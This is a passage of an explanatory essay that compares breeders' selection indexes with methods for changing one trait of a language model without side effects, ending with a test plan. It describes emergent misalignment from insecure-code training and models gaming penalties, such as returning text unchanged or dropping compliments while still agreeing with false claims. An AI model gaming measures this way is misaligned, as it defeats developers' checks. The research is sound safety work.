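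Some researchers reject the idea of a new character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for explaining the effect by how similar the training data and test questions look to the model before training, without treating the model as a person. A practical advantage of this explanation, if it works, is that developers could measure the similarity in advance.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, and proposes a test. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while forcing it to give its original questionnaire answers whenever a prompt assigns it a character. If the Assistant still became harmful, the model could have switched characters without losing the ability to tell them apart.

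For warmth, the evidence suggests more than one cause. The validating language in the training answers could teach agreement directly. But prompting a model to be warm, without training it on such answers, had similar though weaker effects, so some of the link between warmth and agreement must have existed before the training, as a shared feature or as part of a warm character.

### Where the genetic parallel fails

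A developer can separate correlated traits by writing examples of the missing combination by hand, as Murray and colleagues did with questions about real inventions. This is much faster than waiting for recombination to break up linkage disequilibrium, as breeders must.

The distinction between pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium is also less stable in a model than in animals. Genes that are often inherited together remain separate genes, but if Minegishi and colleagues are right, traits that often occur together in the pre-training text acquire neighboring features in the model. The association in the data would then become part of the model's structure, and correcting the fine-tuning data might no longer be enough to separate the traits.

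A character is a set of traits that the model can adopt all at once. It has no clear counterpart among genes and is more like a breed. A farmer who replaces Holsteins with Jerseys to get one trait also gets the Jerseys' other traits. The Price equation can describe such a replacement if we treat characters as the members of the population, but we need to know how much training changes the probability of each character.

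Even the comparison with breeds fails in one respect, because a cow passes on the same genes whatever the farmer's reason for choosing her, while the context of a request can change what a language model learns from the same answer. Training on the same insecure code led to broad misalignment when the user hadn't asked for insecure code, but had no similar effect when the user had. A table of genetic covariances doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a forecast for a language model has to account for the training prompts as well as the traits in the answers.

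## Moving one trait while holding others still

Dairy breeders halted the decline in fertility by adding fertility, or traits related to it, to their selection index. The theory behind these indexes shows how to change one trait while holding another still, and how much this slows progress on the first. Some methods for language models follow the same logic. Others intervene on the model's activations, which has no counterpart in breeding.

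### Selection indexes

Smith proposed in 1936 that plant breeders rank their plants by a weighted sum of several traits, and Hazel's paper of 1943 called such a sum a selection index. The breeder starts by deciding what one extra unit of each trait is worth. If a lists these values, the best weights are

b = P⁻¹Ga

where P is the table of variances and covariances of the measured traits and G is the genetic table from the Lande equation. In *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022) describe the index as a regression. Nobody can observe an animal's total genetic value, so the index estimates it from traits that breeders can measure.

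Traits X and Y from the earlier example have genetic variances of 50 and 30, a genetic correlation of 0.6, phenotypic variances of 100 each and a phenotypic correlation of 0.3. Suppose X is worth 1 per unit and Y is worth nothing. The formula gives weights of 0.47 for X and 0.09 for Y. Y has a positive weight because an animal with a high Y probably also has good genes for X. A breeder who uses these weights at a selection intensity of 1 will raise Y by 2.7 units per generation without caring about it, slightly more than the 2.3 units from selecting on X alone.

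A simpler approach is to set a minimum standard for each trait and reject every candidate that misses one. This loses good candidates that fall just short on a single trait. Marulanda, Mi and colleagues (2021) compared the methods for hybrid wheat in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection*. By their calculations, minimum standards would raise the combined value of yield and protein by 0.88 units a year, compared with 1.05 for Smith and Hazel's index.

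### What it costs to hold a trait still

In 1959 Kempthorne and Nordskog added a restriction to the index, which is that selection must not change the average breeding value of a chosen trait. For X and Y, the Lande equation turns this into one line:

ΔY = 23.2 β_X + 30 β_Y = 0

The solution is β_Y = −0.775 β_X, so the breeder ranks animals by X − 0.775Y. The coefficient 0.775 is the genetic covariance of X and Y divided by the genetic variance of Y. *Changes in genetic parameters under restricted index selection* credits this rule to Morley (1955).

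Selecting against Y also reduces the change in X, because the two traits share genes. X now changes by 50 β_X − 23.2 × 0.775 β_X = 32 β_X, or 64% of the 50 β_X the breeder would get without the restriction. For any two traits, the remaining share is 1 − r², where r is their genetic correlation. The table uses β_X = 0.1.

| Genetic correlation | Weight on Y in the index | Gain in X | Share of the unrestricted gain |
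|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | −0.39 | 4.6 | 91% |
| 0.6 | −0.77 | 3.2 | 64% |
| 0.9 | −1.16 | 0.95 | 19% |

A weak correlation costs almost nothing and a strong one costs nearly everything. The sign of the correlation makes no difference to the cost.

Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, call the response that remains under such a restriction conditional evolvability. The share of the genetic variance that remains available is the trait's autonomy, as *Evolvability and constraint in the evolution of three‐dimensional flower morphology* explains. For any number of traits, Bolstad, Hansen and colleagues (2014) give the formula in *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms*:

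c(β) = 1 / (β′G⁻¹β)

where β has length 1. With β pointing along X, the formula gives 32 for the example, as before.

A breeder selecting for trait X can lose more of the gain with each additional trait held constant. Suppose X has a genetic correlation of 0.3 with each of nine other traits, which are uncorrelated with one another. Holding one of the nine constant leaves 91% of the gain in X, but holding all nine constant leaves 1 − 9 × 0.3² = 19%. A developer who wants to change one trait of a chatbot and freeze 23 others could face a similar problem even if no single correlation is strong.

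### When the 1 − r² rule applies

The rule compares two breeding programs with the same β_X, but a breeder usually has a fixed number of animals and keeps a fixed fraction of them. At a selection intensity of 1, selecting on X − 0.775Y raises X by 3.0 units, compared with 5 for selecting on X alone, so 60% of the gain remains instead of 64%. The gap between these percentages depends on how closely the measured traits reflect the animals' genes.

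Marulanda and colleagues' wheat calculations also hold the budget fixed, and they let the breeder redesign the trials for each index. The loss in yield was then somewhat smaller than the rule suggests:

| Trait held still | Genetic correlation with yield | Yearly gain in yield, yield alone | Yearly gain in yield, other trait held still | Loss | Loss under the 1 − r² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
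| Protein content | −0.40 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 10% | 16% |
| Sedimentation volume (a measure of baking quality) | −0.18 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 2% | 3% |

These results come from model calculations rather than from grown wheat. They also show when a restriction is a mistake. For two equally valuable traits with a genetic correlation of −0.5, the ordinary index produced 13.5% more total value than the restricted one. With a correlation of +0.5, it produced 112% more, because the restriction prevented a welcome side effect.

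The restriction also requires an accurate G. If the true genetic correlation were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the index X − 0.775Y would lower Y by about 0.8 units per generation. Even an accurate G goes out of date, because selection on a restricted index also changes gene frequencies.

### A penalty in the reward

The nearest equivalent for reinforcement learning is to subtract points for the unwanted trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, the reward

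r_new = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s is the answer's score for the unwanted trait and λ is the size of the penalty.

In the approximation for weak training pressure, ΔT ≈ β Cov(s, r), the penalty changes the covariance to Cov(s, r) − λ Var(s), which is zero when λ = Cov(s, r) / Var(s). This is Morley's rule applied to answers instead of animals. In the earlier example, a model flattered in 30% of its answers, and those answers scored 0.5 points higher on average. The covariance was 0.105 and the variance of a yes-or-no trait at 30% is 0.21, so λ should be 0.5, which cancels the average advantage of flattery.

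The reduction in reward improvement also follows the breeders' rule. A share of 1 − ρ² of the improvement remains, where ρ is the correlation between the trait and the original reward. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, canceling flattery's advantage of 0.5 points reduces the improvement by 5%. Canceling an advantage of 1.5 points would reduce it by 47%.

A fixed penalty is right only at the start, because both the covariance and the variance change as the model learns. A developer could instead raise λ whenever the measured trait rises above its original level and lower it when the trait falls below. Biologists call the natural equivalent stabilizing selection. Bolstad and colleagues note that the target trait's remaining response depends on whether such selection exists, but not on how strong it is. The strength does determine how far the other trait moves before the forces balance.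 In the example with X and Y, if the push against Y grows by 0.01 for each unit that Y rises, Y settles about 8 units above its starting level. If the push grows by 0.02 per unit, Y settles about 4 units above.

The same restriction can apply directly to the weights. In the earlier model with two weights, the gradients were g_A = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, −1). Subtracting the part of g_A that lies along g_B leaves (1.5, 1.5). Moving the weights by 0.01 times this vector leaves B unchanged and raises A by 0.045 instead of 0.05, which is 10% less. B is only guaranteed to stay unchanged for one small step, and only if the training algorithm doesn't rescale each weight's step after the subtraction, as Adam does.

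### Changing one property of a text

Chang and colleagues tested several remedies on a task where they could measure side effects without a judge model. They asked models to rewrite news articles, Reddit posts, film synopses and passages from novels, then used fixed formulas to score reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Typical instructions were to make the text slightly more formal or much shorter.

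The measure of side effects is the length of the unrequested part of the change divided by the length of the whole change. It is 0 if the text moved only in the requested direction and 1 if none of the movement was along that direction. The best model on this measure, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median of 0.72, so the unrequested part was about as large as the requested part. Larger and newer models came closer to the requested amount of change but had hardly any fewer side effects. However, the measure overstates how much the models altered properties that users had not asked to change, because most requests named three properties, and changing those three in the wrong proportions also counts as a side effect.

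Pairs of properties provide cleaner evidence. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make text harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well. Its median error was higher when it was asked to move the two properties in opposite directions (0.54) than in the same direction (0.40).

The researchers tried adding "don't change anything else" to the prompt, explaining how to edit each property, and asking the model to explain its edits before making them. Some versions of the prompt reduced side effects a little, but the median stayed close to the top of the scale.

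Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower median error than any larger model had with one. It could therefore produce good rewrites, but rarely did. Finding them took a lot of compute, since doubling the number of attempts never reduced the median error by more than 0.031.

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more common. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with three different rewards to change either reading difficulty or formality and leave the other alone. In the table, a model that returned the text unchanged would get an error of 1 on the requested property.

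| Version | Average error on the requested property | Average unrequested share of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Rewarded only for the requested property | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Rewarded only for avoiding side effects | 1.46 | 0.03 |
| Rewarded for both | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Rewarding only the target more than doubled the side effects. When both goals were rewarded, the side effects returned to about their original level and the model made far more of the requested change. Adding the second goal did not slow progress on the first here, although the restricted index would lead us to expect that, and the error on the requested property fell by almost half. Chang and colleagues suspect that a reward for one property alone is too vague, because every level of the other property earns the same score.

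Training did not clearly weaken the link between the two properties. Before training, side effects were larger for requests that went against the association (0.33) than for requests that followed it (0.22). Afterward, both figures were 0.32. The gap closed mainly because side effects grew for requests that followed the association, though Chang and colleagues take it as a sign of more independent control. The training experiment covers just one small model and two properties, and the researchers warn that more properties could bring new difficulties.

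### Blocking a direction during training

Other methods leave the reward and the training examples as they are and alter the activations while the model learns. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call theirs concept ablation fine-tuning. They first look for directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, using tools such as sparse autoencoders, and people decide which directions to block. During fine-tuning, the program removes each blocked direction d from the activations at every step:

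h → h − (h · d)d

where d has length 1. The model can't use the blocked direction to fit the training answers, so training has to find another way to fit them. Afterward the developer stops removing the direction and the model runs normally.

The method needs no new training data, and it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in models fine-tuned on insecure code while still letting them learn the coding task. But it protects only against concepts that someone has found and recognized as unwanted. A behavior may also depend on several directions, as refusals did in the steering experiments, and training can then use any direction the method hasn't blocked.

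In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) steer a model toward sycophancy during training to prevent it from becoming sycophantic. Suppose fitting the training answers requires the activations to move from 1 to 3 along the sycophancy direction. If steering supplies the extra 2, the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the developer stops steering after training, the activations return to about 1. Inoculation prompting works similarly but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

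Chen and colleagues tested this method for malice, sycophancy and making up facts on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method limited the unwanted changes and damaged general knowledge less than steering the finished model away from the trait. Steering at a single layer did not always prevent the change completely. Grant and colleagues' experiments suggest that the shift that steering supplies explains only part of the protection.

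Both methods need a direction that represents the unwanted trait and little else. If the direction for sycophancy also partly represents warmth, blocking it will make the model worse at learning warmth, which the training may have been meant to teach.

### Steering only when an honesty score is low

A developer can also steer a trained model only when it is about to misbehave. This gated steering reduced some side effects in Siu and colleagues' benchmark, where the gate turned steering on or off based on the user's prompt. A finer gate responds to each token the model writes.

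Researchers had Llama-3.3-70B answer the same questions under honest and malicious instructions, and trained a classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier provides both a direction for steering and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. The researchers compared three rules for steering. For each rule, the table shows the model's honesty on the MASK benchmark and how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the original model's on ordinary requests, where 50% means no loss of quality.

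| Rule | Honesty | Steered answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54% | 50% |
| Add the same vector to every token | 77% | 9% |
| Move each token on the dishonest side to a fixed honest value | 81% | 9% |
| Move each token on the dishonest side in proportion to its distance from the boundary | 76% | 42% |

A gate alone did not protect the model's other abilities. Much ordinary text lay close to the boundary or slightly on the dishonest side, and the second rule moved all of it a long way. The third rule barely moved tokens that were just across the boundary, and it kept almost all of the honesty benefit.

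The same direction partly repaired a model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. The model's honesty rose from 46% to 75–79%, well above its level before that training. Its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 41% to 21–24%, so much of the bad behavior did not depend on this direction. The comparison of rules measured general ability but not sycophancy, refusal and the other traits that steering often disturbs. The best layer differed between models, so it has to be found separately for each new model.

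### Two weaknesses of every penalty

A penalty protects only the traits that someone measures, and it can change others that would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose a third trait, Z, has a genetic variance of 30, no genetic correlation with X and a genetic correlation of 0.6 with Y. Selecting on X alone does not change Z. Selecting on X − 0.775Y keeps Y constant, but it lowers Z by 1.4 units per generation because it selects against Y. The breeder will find this out only by measuring Z.

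Language models can show the same pattern. When Ma and colleagues trained models to resist baseless objections, the training often made them less open to good evidence.

The other weakness is that a model may learn to satisfy the measure without changing the trait it is meant to measure. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B returned the text unchanged in 13% of Chang and colleagues' requests, which gives a perfect score for side effects. The version they rewarded only for avoiding side effects scored 0.03 on that measure and was further from the requested change than if it had done nothing. A penalty on flattery could fail less visibly. If the judge mostly detects compliments, the model can drop them and keep agreeing with false claims, since praise and agreement are partly separate inside the models researchers have examined.

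Measuring the trait inside the model doesn't avoid this, because an internal score may fall while the behavior stays the same. Soubki and colleagues froze the layers below the measurement, but this may be impractical in real training, so they recommend rechecking internal measures at different stages of training and recalibrating them if necessary. A developer should also keep at least one measure of each important trait out of the reward, because the model can't have adapted to a test that never affected its training.

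### A test plan

A developer who wants to change one trait, such as warmth, can check for side effects as follows.

1. Choose the traits to measure before training begins. The list should include the target, the traits that a system prompt for the target already moves, those that tend to drift in any fine-tuning, and the few whose failure would be most harmful, even if nobody expects them to change. Where possible, use questions with known answers for at least some of them. Decide how large a change in each would be unacceptable.

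2. Score the unchanged model twice to see how much of any later change could be noise. For a behavior that appears in 30% of answers, detecting a change of 5 percentage points takes about 670 answers from each version of the model, and detecting a change of 10 points takes about 170.

3. Train several copies on neutral data of the same kind and amount, preferably the same conversations with their original replies. Changes that also appear in these copies come from fine-tuning in general. Repeating the run matters because a list of 24 traits will produce about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

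4. Push the target in both directions. Suppose sycophancy rises by 3 points when the developer trains for warmth and falls by 1 point when training for coldness. Half the difference, 2 points, is the part that reverses with the target. Half the sum, 1 point, is a change that happens either way, and the neutral copies should show something similar.

5. Use at least three strengths, for instance half, normal and double. If the side effect grows in proportion to the change in the target, a linear forecast is reasonable within that range. If it jumps at the highest strength, the developer should stay well below it. Broiler breeders discovered such a limit only after the birds' hearts had begun to fail.

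6. Add the penalty or other remedy and repeat the whole set of measurements, including traits that had been stable. Compare versions that have moved the target by the same amount, since a remedy that merely weakens the training will also reduce the side effects.

7. Test during training as well as at the end, and again after every later training run. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning, since much of the change can come early. A later run with a different purpose can undo a correction or create a new link between traits, so the results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next.
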